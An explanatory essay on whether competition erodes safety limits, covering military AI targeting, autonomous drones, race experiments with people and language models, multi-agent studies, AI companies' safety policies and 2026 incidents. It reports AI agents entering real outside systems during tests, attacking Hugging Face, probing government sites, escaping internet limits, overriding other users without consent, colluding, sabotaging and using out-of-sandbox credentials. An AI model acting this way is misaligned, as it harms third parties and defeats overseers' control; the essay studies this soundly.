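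If the reports are right, the Israeli army loosened its criteria for assassinations after Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023. According to the account that Fortune (2024) summarises, the army had previously allowed assassinations only of people it had thoroughly assessed and found to be senior Hamas operatives. Hamas had no comparable AI system, so the pressure came from the war rather than from an AI race. Outsiders also can't check whether the looser criteria have outlasted the fighting.

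The case also makes it harder to distinguish unreliable systems from weakly constrained ones. A wrong name was an error by the army's own standards, but the person who might die from it was Palestinian. It is very hard to imagine the army accepting a system that mistook its own soldiers for the enemy 10% of the time.

### Drones that finish the attack alone

In Ukraine, each side's jamming has given the other a direct reason to reduce human control over its drones. A pilot usually steers a small attack drone by radio while watching video from its camera. Jamming can break that link in the last few hundred metres before the target, so both armies have worked on drones that can complete the attack without a pilot. In the most common version, the pilot picks a target on the screen, and software then keeps the drone pointed at it even if the signal is lost.

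The advantage can be large. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American research institute, reported in March 2025 that autonomous navigation raised the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20% to 70–80%. At the midpoints of these ranges, an army would need an average of about 1.3 drones per hit instead of almost seven, assuming each drone succeeds independently.

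Some systems go further. *New Scientist* reported in October 2023 that drones from the Ukrainian company Saker had found and attacked targets without a human operator, though only on a small scale. In June 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence agency said that a Russian drone, the V2U, could search for and choose targets by itself. These claims come from a manufacturer and an enemy's intelligence agency, neither of which is neutral, and it is hard to tell from a wreck or a video whether a person chose the target. The use of software for the final approach is much better documented than the use of drones that choose whom to attack.

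This case allows an unusually clear comparison between having a rival and not having one. A pilot with a reliable signal can turn the drone away if a child or a friendly soldier appears, and the army would have little reason to give up that control if nobody were jamming the signal. Ukraine is also fighting largely on its own territory, so a drone that hits the wrong person may well kill a Ukrainian. Its army has accepted that risk in exchange for many more hits on an invading force, much as Haig accepted the risk from his own gas.

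### Culture, retaliation and desperation

Legro uses military culture, meaning an armed service's beliefs about the right way to fight, to explain why some limits hold. He compares Britain and Germany in the Second World War because both faced the same war and had accepted the same limits. He argues that a service that believes in a kind of weapon will treat an accident as a reason to use more of it, while a service that dislikes the weapon will explain the accident away.

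The British air force believed that bombing cities could win a war. When 12 German planes bombed London by mistake in August 1940, Britain sent about 100 bombers to Berlin. The German air force mostly saw its job as supporting the army, and it had ignored British raids on German towns that May. Neither army liked gas. British officers thought it complicated the battlefield, and it would have slowed the fast advances that German plans relied on.

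Legro tests four theories against seven episodes. His own predicts all seven outcomes correctly, while the usual theory of military organisations, that they always want to escalate, predicts three. This is a good result from a small sample, and he assessed each service's culture knowing what it had gone on to do. The American submarine order also fits his theory badly. As Wisecup explains, the Navy had trained its submarine captains to attack warships and to be cautious. Some thought that if they torpedoed merchant ships without warning, other navies could hunt them down as pirates. They had practised few of the tactics they would need, and yet the limit disappeared on the first day. (Legro's article concerns accidents, so he might reply that a deliberate order is another matter.)

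James Morrow, another political scientist, puts more weight on retaliation. In a study of how states followed the laws of war in the twentieth century, he found that each side's conduct tended to match its enemy's, especially when both had ratified the relevant treaty. That fits the history of gas well, including its use in Ethiopia and China, where the victims could not reply in kind. It also helps explain the US submarine campaign against Japan, which depended on imports by sea. Japan's own submarines mostly hunted warships, so the US Navy had little to fear from retaliation. Morrow also found that reciprocity works less well when individual soldiers can break a rule on their own, because the enemy can't tell whether a violation was one soldier's crime or a policy. A gas attack needs orders from above, so the enemy can more easily recognise it as policy.

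Alexander Downes emphasises desperation. He finds that states attack civilians when a war becomes long and costly and they want to win while saving their own soldiers' lives, or when they want to seize land that the civilians live on. In costly wars of attrition, democracies were no less likely than other states to do this and may have been more likely. The British use of gas at Loos fits this account, since they wanted to break a deadlock. Germany in 1945 does not, because it was extremely desperate and still did not use gas in battle. The American order came before the war had become costly, though Stark may have expected it to.

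Of the three, retaliation seems the most useful for predicting whether a limit on harming an enemy will survive, though culture seems to determine the outcome in some of the cases that retaliation can't predict.

### What the public will accept

Democratic governments might also keep limits because voters want them. A 2013 survey by the political scientist Charli Carpenter found that a majority of Americans opposed weapons that choose and attack targets without human control, as did 73% of active-duty military personnel. Carpenter describes the survey in *How Not to Measure the Public Conscience* (Duck of Minerva, 2016).

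In *Public opinion and the politics of the killer robots debate* (2016), Michael Horowitz tested how firm that opposition was by randomly giving Americans different versions of a question about autonomous weapons. People were significantly more willing to develop the weapons if they read that other countries or armed groups were developing them, and much more willing to use them if doing so would protect American troops. In a talk covered by The Colgate Maroon-News in *Public Attitude Toward Autonomous Weapons Systems*, Horowitz said "those morals qualms go away" when adversaries already have the technology.

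People were randomly assigned to read about a rival, so the rival must explain the difference in support. None of the historical cases can show that a rival had such an effect. But these were opinions about an imaginary weapon, from people who would not be held responsible for the result. Carpenter objected that Horowitz had added only the kind of context that makes the weapons look better. Horowitz replied in Duck of Minerva (2016) that a question without context is also biased, since someone who dislikes all weapons will oppose autonomous ones too.

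A later experiment with 999 Americans supports the view that these attitudes depend on circumstances, although it did not repeat the test with a rival. Participants read about a United Nations operation against insurgents in which a commander could use an autonomous drone or a human-controlled one. Their support depended strongly on which drone they believed was more likely to hit the wrong target. So a government could win support for autonomous weapons by pointing to an enemy who has them or by showing that they make fewer mistakes, and the second approach gives it a reason to build reliable ones.

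### From weapons to AI

The limits that protected outsiders gave way most easily when the outsiders could not retaliate. This suggests that armies are less likely to keep AI systems weakly armed or heavily constrained against a much weaker enemy. Fear of retaliation might restrain equally matched armies, as it did with gas, but an army that can see a gas attack can't see that its enemy has lowered the score at which a targeting system recommends a strike, or cut the time for human review from ten minutes to 20 seconds.

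States handled dangers to their own side differently. At Loos the soldiers could see the gas coming back, and the army had better equipment within months. The bombs at Goldsboro did not explode, so officials could go on saying for decades that they were safe. An army would likewise repair or get rid of an AI system that ignored orders every week. A system that failed only in a rare crisis would be more like the bombs, and rivalry would make it easier for the people in charge to put off an expensive repair. AI may be even harder to check than a circuit board, because some models can detect when engineers are testing them.

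A submarine captain may be a better comparison for an AI agent than a bomb, partly because a captain can misjudge his orders. On 3 September 1939, the day Britain entered the war, Fritz-Julius Lemp of the German submarine U-30 torpedoed the British passenger liner *Athenia*, and 112 people died. Hitler had ordered his captains to obey the rules because he hoped to avoid a wider war with Britain and keep the United States out. Dönitz had repeated the order that day. The evening was clear, and Lemp came close enough to see that the ship carried no guns, yet he said he had taken it for an armed cruiser. Legro doubts that Lemp sank a liner on purpose, and blames the service for teaching its captains above all to be aggressive and not to miss a chance.

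Germany had wanted captains who were ruthless towards the enemy and obedient to Berlin, but on the first day one captain was ruthless and disobedient. A single captain can't show how AI systems will behave. But a military that trains an AI agent to attack quickly and then adds an instruction to hold back should test whether the agent still follows that instruction when presented with a tempting target.

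## How people and AI models behave in simulated races

Unlike a real war, a small simulated race lets experimenters set the rules and count how often the players choose speed over safety. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paid volunteers to act as companies competing for "technological supremacy". Other researchers then put AI models in the same race.

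### Two companies and a prize

In each round, both players chose at the same time between Safe development, which moved their company forward by 1 step, and Unsafe development, which moved it forward by 1.5. Each round also paid a little game money. If both chose Safe, they got 1 each, and if both chose Unsafe, they got 2 each. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player got 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last, so a race would last nine rounds on average.

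The company with the most steps won a prize of 100, worth £2, and tied companies got 50 each. But a winner could suffer a setback and lose everything it had earned in the race. The chance of a setback rose with the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. If the maximum was 60%, a winner who had chosen Unsafe in a third of the rounds had a 20% chance of losing everything. The losing company couldn't suffer a setback, so it kept its round payments.

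Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions in advance. They expected people to play more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%. They also expected a person's taste for risk, which they measured with a choice between coin-flip gambles, to predict Unsafe choices. Neither prediction held. Among the 338 participants in the main analysis, people chose Unsafe 56% of the time at both levels of risk.

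The figure was 64% in the 10% condition, but the difference is hard to interpret because the researchers added that condition later, with a different mix of participants. South Africans made up 69% of participants in the 10% condition but only 23% in the 60% condition.

### What the rules reward

If each player picks Safe or Unsafe at the start and never switches, then over nine rounds two Safe players each get 59 (half the prize plus 9). Two Unsafe players each get 68 (half the prize plus 18) multiplied by the chance of avoiding a setback. The other cases are calculated the same way.

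| Maximum risk | Both Safe | Both Unsafe | Unsafe against a Safe rival | Safe against an Unsafe rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61.2 | 109.4 | 5.4 |
| 60% | 59 | 27.2 | 48.6 | 5.4 |
| 90% | 59 | 6.8 | 12.2 | 5.4 |

At 10%, a player does better by choosing Unsafe whatever the rival does, and two Unsafe players do slightly better than two Safe ones. The 64% is therefore not evidence of recklessness.

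The race is a coordination game at both 60% and 90%. At 60%, a player should choose Safe if it is at least 68% sure that its rival will. At 90%, being 3% sure is enough. By this calculation, people had far more reason to be careful at 90%, yet they behaved almost identically in both cases.

Real players could switch between Safe and Unsafe during the race, though, which makes always choosing Safe easy to exploit. A rival can choose Unsafe once, then play Safe for the rest of the race and win by half a step. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 60%, this strategy carries a risk of less than 7% and is worth about 103. Always choosing Safe is therefore never an equilibrium in the model Fernández Domingos and Han built to interpret their results. When the maximum risk is 90%, the model's only equilibrium is to start with Safe and then copy the rival's last move.

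The rules can also reward a player for losing narrowly. Against a rival who always chooses Unsafe, a player who starts Safe and then switches to Unsafe stays half a step behind. Over nine rounds, that player keeps 16.6 for certain, compared with an expected 6.8 at the 90% level if it had chosen Unsafe from the start. In the formal race models, however, a disaster usually ruins the losers too.

### Copying a rival and falling behind

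After their predictions failed, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns. The clearest was that people were more likely to choose Unsafe if their rival had just done so. In their fullest model, the odds were about 1.8 times as high (coefficient 0.607), so someone who would otherwise choose Unsafe half the time would choose it about 65% of the time.

This doesn't show that one player's choice caused the other's, since the two shared a history of earlier rounds. Some pairs may also have been hastier than others. The analysis the researchers planned in advance allows for such differences, and its coefficient is only 0.282, which narrowly misses statistical significance.

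The evidence is weaker for the claim in the paper's title, that falling behind drives Unsafe choices. When both players had chosen Safe in the previous round, players who were further behind were more likely to choose Unsafe. But this result is barely statistically significant, and it is no longer significant when the model leaves out first-round choices. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe themselves, the estimated effects are small and in the opposite direction.

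Fear of losing isn't the only possible explanation, because a player too far behind to catch up gains 1.4 in every round by choosing Unsafe and has no setback to worry about.

Every participant also had a rival throughout, so the experiment can't show the effect of competition. The same people might have chosen Unsafe quite often even without a rival, since it paid more in every round.

### Language models in the same race

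In *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026), seven language models played the two-company race against copies of themselves. Over the first five rounds, OpenAI's two small models chose Unsafe 17% (GPT-5-nano) and 54% (GPT-5.4-nano) of the time, Anthropic's models 22% (Claude Sonnet 5) and 33% (Claude Opus 5), and three of Google's Gemini Flash models between 73% and 83%.

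The models also responded to risk in different ways. The table gives the share of Unsafe choices for people and for the five models with published figures at each level of risk. (The figures for people leave out the first round.)

| Player | 10% maximum risk | 60% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| GPT-5-nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |
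| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |

Opus 5's choices changed the most with the level of risk. It chose Unsafe almost every time at 10% risk and almost never at 90%, and its average Unsafe rate of 33% suggests that it mostly chose Safe at 60% too. This is close to the best strategy, given the payoffs, for a player who trusts its rival. GPT-5-nano looks safer at 10%, but its caution cost it money and protected nobody else, because a setback harmed only the winner. A low Unsafe rate in this game is therefore poor evidence that a model is well aligned.

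People varied much more than any single model. Pham and colleagues sorted the human players into four types, with 39% in a cautious type, 50% in a more aggressive one and about 6% in each of the other two. When they sorted the models' games the same way, 99% of GPT-5-nano's games were of the cautious type, while almost all of the Gemini models' games fell into two less cautious types. Only GPT-5.4-nano's games included all four types.

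This comparison is a little unfair because it compares hundreds of different people with one model playing the same game 60 to 120 times. One person's choices might look just as uniform over that many races. But the uniformity could still matter in practice, because if many companies delegate decisions to the same model, they may all take the same risk at once.

An owner can also change a model's behaviour with a single sentence. The researchers told models that their company's executive had one of six attitudes to risk. Moving from the most cautious attitude to the boldest raised the share of Unsafe choices by 50.5 to 98.3 percentage points, depending on the model. People's measured taste for risk had almost no connection with how they played. So a company that wants its agent to take risks may be able to use an obedient model instead of a misaligned one.

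It is unclear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested comprehension in detail only on an older, smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but correctly worked out the state of the race after a move only 22% of the time and the expected payoffs only 17%. When they replaced the words "Safe" and "Unsafe" with the letters P and Q, the model's choices depended partly on which letter meant Safe.

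### More than two companies

The races with three, four and five companies used only the two OpenAI models. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16% of the time with three companies, 27% with four and 22% with five. GPT-5.4-nano did so 84%, 87% and 84% of the time, so neither model chose Unsafe steadily more often as the number of companies increased.

GPT-5.4-nano chose Unsafe far more often in these three-company races than in races between two companies. Pham and colleagues warn against attributing this to the third company, because they had no properly matched two-company races for comparison. Adding companies also lengthened the prompt and changed the payoffs.

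With a maximum risk of 60%, adding a third company turns the coordination game into a prisoner's dilemma, in which Unsafe is the better choice whatever the others do. Each company gets about 36 over nine rounds if all three always choose Safe and 18 if all three choose Unsafe, while a company that alone chooses Unsafe gets 46. The game changes mainly because a three-way tie is worth only a third of the prize, while an outright win is still worth all of it. At a maximum risk of 90%, a company still does best by choosing Safe if the others do, but GPT-5.4-nano chose Unsafe more than 80% of the time at every level of risk.

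A company's position in the larger races can also be misleading. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe more often when it was behind, as the human study would predict, but with a bold executive it chose Unsafe more often when it was ahead. Pham and colleagues think this was probably because Unsafe moves had put it in the lead.

### When every user has a separate agent

AI agents can also interfere with one another when there is no race or prize. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared a single agent that served all users with a team in which each user had a separate agent. The users had to share something, such as a computing budget, a clinic's calendar or a group food order. Across 77 scenarios in four settings, the separate agents generally produced worse results for the group, even when they could message one another.

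In the computing task, between 4 and 16 researchers each had jobs to run overnight, and the budget couldn't cover them all. A single Opus 5 agent achieved 64% of the best possible result, while separate Opus 5 agents achieved 30% with messages and 7% without. Many agents in the larger teams did nothing. With Sonnet 5, the share of agents that ever acted fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen.

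OpenAI's and Alibaba's models stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, while Opus 5 never did. Runs with such interference usually scored higher for the group, perhaps because an agent had to drop the less important jobs. In the food and travel bookings, at least one agent overrode another user's request in 65% to 77% of runs, depending on the model. Claude agents made unsupported claims about other people in more than half of their runs.

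Much of this looks like bad coordination rather than rivalry. Agents often placed a group order before reading another agent's message. Paliskara and colleagues reran failed Opus 5 orders and blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages. The agent honoured the request in 73% of these reruns, compared with 46% of reruns without the block. Adding a team leader helped in the computing task.

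Dividing work among AI agents can make them less careful about safety even when they all serve the same owner. Jones (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, found that agents in teams checked for safety problems less often than single agents, and were more likely to ignore a problem or treat it as someone else's job. A study of competing AI companies therefore has to separate the effect of having a rival from the effect of having several agents.

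Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports collusion and sabotage among Claude agents. Paliskara and colleagues cite it as evidence that agents with incompatible goals can easily end up in a "turf war".

### The missing experiment

A few studies have come close to testing what rivalry adds. In *The Hunger Game Debate* (2025), language models argued with one another, and they exaggerated, used inflammatory language and became aggressive mostly when a prompt told them to compete. Sakib and colleagues, who ran the meme market described earlier, compared agents under financial pressure alone with agents in a tournament. In the tournament, Mistral Large was even less likely to acknowledge what it was doing when it chose the most harmful memes. But neither study involved a choice between speed and avoiding a disaster that could strike everyone.

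A better experiment would randomly assign people to the same race under different conditions:

| Condition | Opponent | What a player gets for falling short |
|---|---|---|
| No race | None | The prize is guaranteed, barring a setback |
| Target | None, but the player must reach a set number of steps | Nothing |
| Mild rivalry | Another player | Half the prize |
| Ordinary rivalry | Another player | Nothing |
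| Hostile rivalry | Another player | A fine |

The researchers could set the targets at the steps that real rivals had reached in earlier races. A player with a target would face about the same odds as one with a rival, so comparing the two would show whether people react to the rival or only to the risk of missing out. The last three conditions would vary enmity by changing how much a player suffers when the other side wins.

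A setback for the winner should also wipe out the loser's earnings. This would remove the reward for losing narrowly, because the guaranteed 16.6 at the 90% level would become an expected 1.7. It would also make caution harder to justify, since a careful player would lose their earnings too if a hasty rival won and then had a setback. For players who never change course, the trust needed to choose Safe at 90% would rise from 3% to about 12%.

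An experiment could study toleration directly by giving volunteers an honest list of each AI agent's faults and letting them choose which agent to send into the race. One fast agent might sometimes hide failed tests from its owner, and another might take money from a bystander. If rivalry made people more willing to choose the second agent but not the first, then rivalry would favour weak constraint rather than misalignment.

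In such an experiment, about 90 participants per condition would usually be enough to detect a difference of ten percentage points in Unsafe choices, and about 360 would be enough to detect five points. These estimates assume that people vary as much as they did in the original study. Conditions with rivals would need more participants, because paired players influence each other. AI models could play the same races far more cheaply, but a thousand runs of one model would show only how that model behaves.

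## What AI companies have done under competitive pressure

Companies rarely admit to accepting a risk because of a rival. Anthropic came close in February 2026, when it rewrote its policy on catastrophic risks and withdrew a promise to stop if its safeguards fell behind. The main reason it gave was what other companies might do.

### A promise to pause

Anthropic first published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy required matching safeguards if a model reached a certain level of ability, such as being able to help someone make a biological weapon. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) called the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable.

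Version 3.0 removed that language. The reasoning, which also appears in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), is that the danger to society depends on what all developers do. If one company paused while others went ahead with weak safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic concedes that this situation "has not yet arisen", but thinks it likely enough to prepare for. It now separates what it will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and no longer promises to follow the industry list even if its rivals do not.

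By its own account, Anthropic had not yet faced a rival whose carelessness made pausing self-defeating, but it gave itself permission in advance to go ahead if that happened.

Anthropic (2026) gave other reasons besides rivalry in its announcement of version 3.0. It said that its tests had become hard to interpret. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low. Slower studies did not show that the risk was high either, and more powerful models were available by the time the studies finished. Some of the safeguards it had planned for later models might also be impossible for one company to build. RAND had described security against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible". Anthropic also complained that governments had turned their attention to competitiveness and growth.

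A company without rivals would have faced the same confusing tests and foreign spies, but it could have waited until someone solved these problems. Waiting lets rivals get ahead, so competition probably explains why Anthropic dropped a requirement it might not be able to meet instead of accepting a long delay. Internal drafts could confirm or refute this if they showed whether Anthropic would have kept its promise had OpenAI and Google made the same one.

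### Promises that depend on rivals

An appendix to the policy sets out what Anthropic will do in three situations. Two involve "highly capable" models, Anthropic's term for AI that could replace its whole research staff at a competitive cost, or that helps to double the pace of AI progress.

| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a highly capable model, or soon will, and clear evidence shows that no competitor will soon have one | Make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, and delay as needed while its lead lasts |
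| Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model, or close to having one, can make that case | Match or exceed the competitors' safety, and delay until it can |
| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

None of these commitments requires a delay in a close race against a careless rival, the situation in which the race models predict the most danger. A single secretive competitor would also release Anthropic from the second commitment, because Anthropic would lack strong evidence about that company's safety. Anthropic warns that it will often not know enough to tell which situation it is in. In a note on version 3.1, Anthropic (2026) adds that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks doing so is appropriate.

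These promises make sense in a coordination game, because careful rivals can then expect Anthropic to be careful too. They would be much less useful in a prisoner's dilemma.

The policy also covers cases where Anthropic decides that AI systems like its own pose a high risk but goes ahead partly because its rivals pose that risk anyway. Anthropic must then explain how its safeguards compare with theirs and how the comparison affected its decision. Its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company, must both approve the analysis. If Anthropic ever publishes one, outsiders will have a dated statement that a company accepted a risk partly because of its competitors, which is something they usually lack.

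### Critics and defenders

Williams and Freund, two researchers at GovAI, which studies AI governance, disliked the new policy at first. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, they argue that dropping the promise makes Anthropic more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks. A pause would also have shown governments that the company took the danger seriously. A report that admits a high risk but justifies deployment will get less attention. Eleven other companies have adopted similar policies, and some might use Anthropic's change as an excuse to weaken theirs.

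Williams and Freund became more positive partly because the old promise was weaker than it looked. A footnote had always allowed Anthropic to loosen its rules in response to a rival. The first version allowed this only in an "extreme emergency", but the second allowed it whenever another developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund had already doubted that Anthropic would really pause, and they prefer an honest policy to a promise the company would not keep.

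They also explain that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because admitting it could trigger expensive safeguards or a halt.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, makes a similar defence in *responsible scaling policy v3* (2026). He writes that Anthropic had always said it might revise key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones, though he accepts that people could easily get the impression it was "binding ourselves to the mast".

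That impression may have influenced rivals even if it was wrong. Expecting Anthropic to stop at a dangerous threshold would have given a rival more reason to stop there too if it mainly feared falling behind, but more reason to continue if it mainly wanted to get ahead.

OpenAI has a similar clause in its Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, which it revised in April 2025. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements. It must first confirm the release and judge that lowering them would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the other developer. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is less specific. In the 2025 version, the company says that its adoption of the framework's measures may depend on whether others adopt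 similar ones.

If every company followed OpenAI's clause, none could be the first to use it, because each would have to wait for another to release something dangerous. But if a single company without such a rule did so, all the others could lower their safeguards, though only to a level just above that company's. The clause would also make toleration of less aligned systems unusually easy to detect, provided OpenAI made the announcement it has promised.

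### Less time to test

In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had cut the time it gave staff and outside groups to test new models for dangers from months to days. People familiar with the tests blamed competitive pressure. One person who had tested GPT-4 said that testers found some of its dangerous abilities only two months into testing. OpenAI replied that automation had made its tests more efficient.

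Both accounts could be true, and how much a shorter testing period matters depends on how much automation speeds up the tests. Suppose testers take two months on average to find a particular danger, and have the same chance of finding it each day until they do. Six months of tests would find it 95% of the time, but one week would find it only 11% of the time. If automation made the testers ten times as fast, a week would find it 69% of the time, which is much better but still worse than six months of the old tests.

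Release dates could help show whether competition or efficiency led companies to shorten their tests. If tests were shortest when a rival was about to launch a model, competition would be the more likely cause. If tests became shorter gradually as the tools improved, and users did not discover more serious faults after release, efficiency would explain more of the change.

Some changes that look like a loss of caution have other explanations. In October 2024, Anthropic doubled the maximum time between its main rounds of tests from three months to six because the shorter interval had led its teams to test often instead of testing well. In May 2025, the month it first activated its stricter safeguards, it stopped requiring those safeguards to protect its models from theft by sophisticated insiders. It argued that few employees could steal a model and that the weapons risk in question came mainly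 from large numbers of users. Anthropic did not mention rivals in either explanation. But removing the requirement in the same month it took effect could also have helped Anthropic avoid a delay, so the records of that decision would be worth reading.

### The incidents of 2026

Between July and September 2026, several AI companies disclosed that their models had entered real outside systems during tests. Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 cybersecurity test runs and at first found three such cases, or about one in 47,000, according to *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* ("OpenAI again pauses frontier model training"), a 2026 article in the Beijing newspaper 北京商报. The test environments were supposed to be isolated but had been misconfigured. Two of the affected companies did not notice until Anthropic told them. Anthropic had disclosed a fourth case by 9 September, and Meta and Google confirmed that their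 models had also entered real companies' systems.

Anthropic judged its models' behaviour misaligned because they discounted evidence that the systems they broke into were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. But nothing published suggests that Anthropic knew beforehand the tests were connected to the internet, so the break-ins are weak evidence of toleration. The companies' responses are better evidence, because by then they knew about the fault.

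OpenAI stopped training its latest models twice in three months. The first halt followed a July attack by its agents on the AI company Hugging Face. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported in August that the company was also moving resources to safety. The second halt came on 25 September, hours after OpenAI said it was reviewing cases in which its agents had gone beyond their instructions on US government websites. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that OpenAI promised to resume only when it was confident it had additional safeguards, and that it expected to pause again.

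A few days before the second halt, an agent in training got past the limits on its internet access. 北京商报 reported that OpenAI's monitoring system raised an alarm within 15 minutes and that human reviewers received it three minutes later. OpenAI decided not to restart that training run, even though the training already penalised such escapes. It said it would begin a new run with more work on alignment. The halt covered training, testing and some internal use of OpenAI's newest models, while ChatGPT and the models it sold to other businesses continued to operate.

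Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security and reliability, froze some of its training environments and paused training that was not essential.

These responses were costly, and companies in the simplest race models would not have chosen them. But OpenAI faced other pressures besides fear of rivals. Lawmakers were demanding a slowdown, employees had resigned, and the company was short of computing power. Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that demand for GPT-6 Astra had led OpenAI to stop accepting new subscribers to its $200-a-month plan. A pause in training is cheaper for a company that can use the same chips to serve paying customers. OpenAI could show how much the shortage mattered by publishing how it used its chips during each halt. It would also help to know whether OpenAI resumed training when the safeguards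 were ready or when a competitor launched something new.

The pauses did not slow new releases much. Gemini 4 Neon was Google's fourth new model in seven weeks, and the independent tester Artificial Analysis ranked it third in November, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. A company can stop training its next model and still sell the one it has just finished, so a pause may take months to affect what customers can buy. At a staff meeting in September, Altman had discussed a voluntary pause coordinated with other companies, but Siddiqui notes that agreement could be difficult.

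### Six weeks in a close race

On 30 November Anthropic announced that, without any incident forcing it to, it had delayed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and make it harder to steal. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, sets out the decision together with proposals for new laws. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes his view that six weeks is "very substantial" when leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If the gap is three months, a six-week delay would use up half of it. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that Anthropic also paused the general release of new advanced models.

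Anthropic paused part of its work nine months after it withdrew its promise to pause. The promises in its appendix probably did not require the pause, because its rivals were too close for it to claim a clear lead.

Anthropic's estimate of the danger had also risen. In September, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer. Ball explains in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (2026) that Amodei had changed his mind because AI systems were helping to build their successors and because OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. On 10 November, Anthropic told investors that it had crossed its own threshold for automated research. Zinner points out in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) that Anthropic based this judgement on what it expected from future models, and did not think its newest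 released model had crossed the threshold. A company without rivals might have slowed down for the same reasons.

Anthropic may also have become better able to afford the delay. It had just raised $81 billion by selling shares to the public, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026). *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's shares then rose by about 7% when the market opened after the announcement. In September, by contrast, AI shares had fallen after company heads called for slower development. The rise suggests that investors don't punish every delay, though one morning's trading can't show that they reward caution.

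Some readers doubted that the delay was real. In the LessWrong discussion of *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), one commenter asked whether Anthropic had simply finished one stage of training and moved its chips to the next, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that moving staff from building models to safety work was a real sacrifice. Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff and was moving more than 100 others. This commenter also thought the race had become less tight, because OpenAI had lost about as much time and Chinese companies were falling behind. Anthropic's original training schedule, dated before the decision, would settle whether the delay changed its plans. If it showed that the delay was agreed only after OpenAI's second halt, that would support the idea that companies find it easier to be cautious when their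 rivals are.

The same commenter defended Anthropic's refusal to stop altogether. If AI has an 80% chance of going well when Anthropic builds it quickly and a 60% chance when someone else does, stopping alone makes a good outcome less likely. This supports staying in the race but doesn't settle how fast to go. If Anthropic has a 50% chance of winning when it hurries, the overall chance of a good outcome is 70%. If greater care raised the chance of a good outcome under Anthropic to 90% but cut its chance of winning to 40%, the overall chance would be 72%, so slowing down would be slightly better even though a less careful rival would win more often.

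The clearest sign that rivalry weakens precautions is a smaller measure that Anthropic announced at the same time. Amodei proposes a rule requiring developers to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more powerful model to help build the next one. Until such a rule exists, Anthropic will try a waiting period of 14 days. Outsiders can almost never compare the precautions a company takes when its rivals are unrestricted with those it would accept if they were restricted too, but these two waiting periods come close to allowing it. Anthropic calls its version experimental, so some of the difference may have another cause. If the company kept to 14 days after the trial ended and moved to 60 only when a law bound its rivals, competition would be the obvious explanation.

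Amodei argues that competition can also improve safety. He tells new recruits to let the companies they turned down know which responsible practice drew them to Anthropic, and says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after hearing this from a few candidates. He calls this a "race to the top". His account of competition for staff is plausible, but it rests on his own experience. He also says that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue for its mission, and it did lose a large customer through its dispute with the Pentagon.

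In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) objects that a company has to stay near the front to have this influence, and that doing so encourages others to race towards superintelligence too. If even Anthropic's standards are too low, rivals that copy both its safeguards and its speed may leave everyone in more danger. Whether the influence is worth the extra speed depends on how much slower the others would have gone without Anthropic, which no one has measured.

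### From 39% to 3.1%

Anthropic tested whether its models would use credentials or files from outside a sandbox (an isolated computing environment) that testers had deliberately weakened. Claude Mythos 5 did so in 39% of scenarios and Claude Mythos 5.2, released on 9 November 2026, in 3.1%, according to Help Net Security's report on the release.

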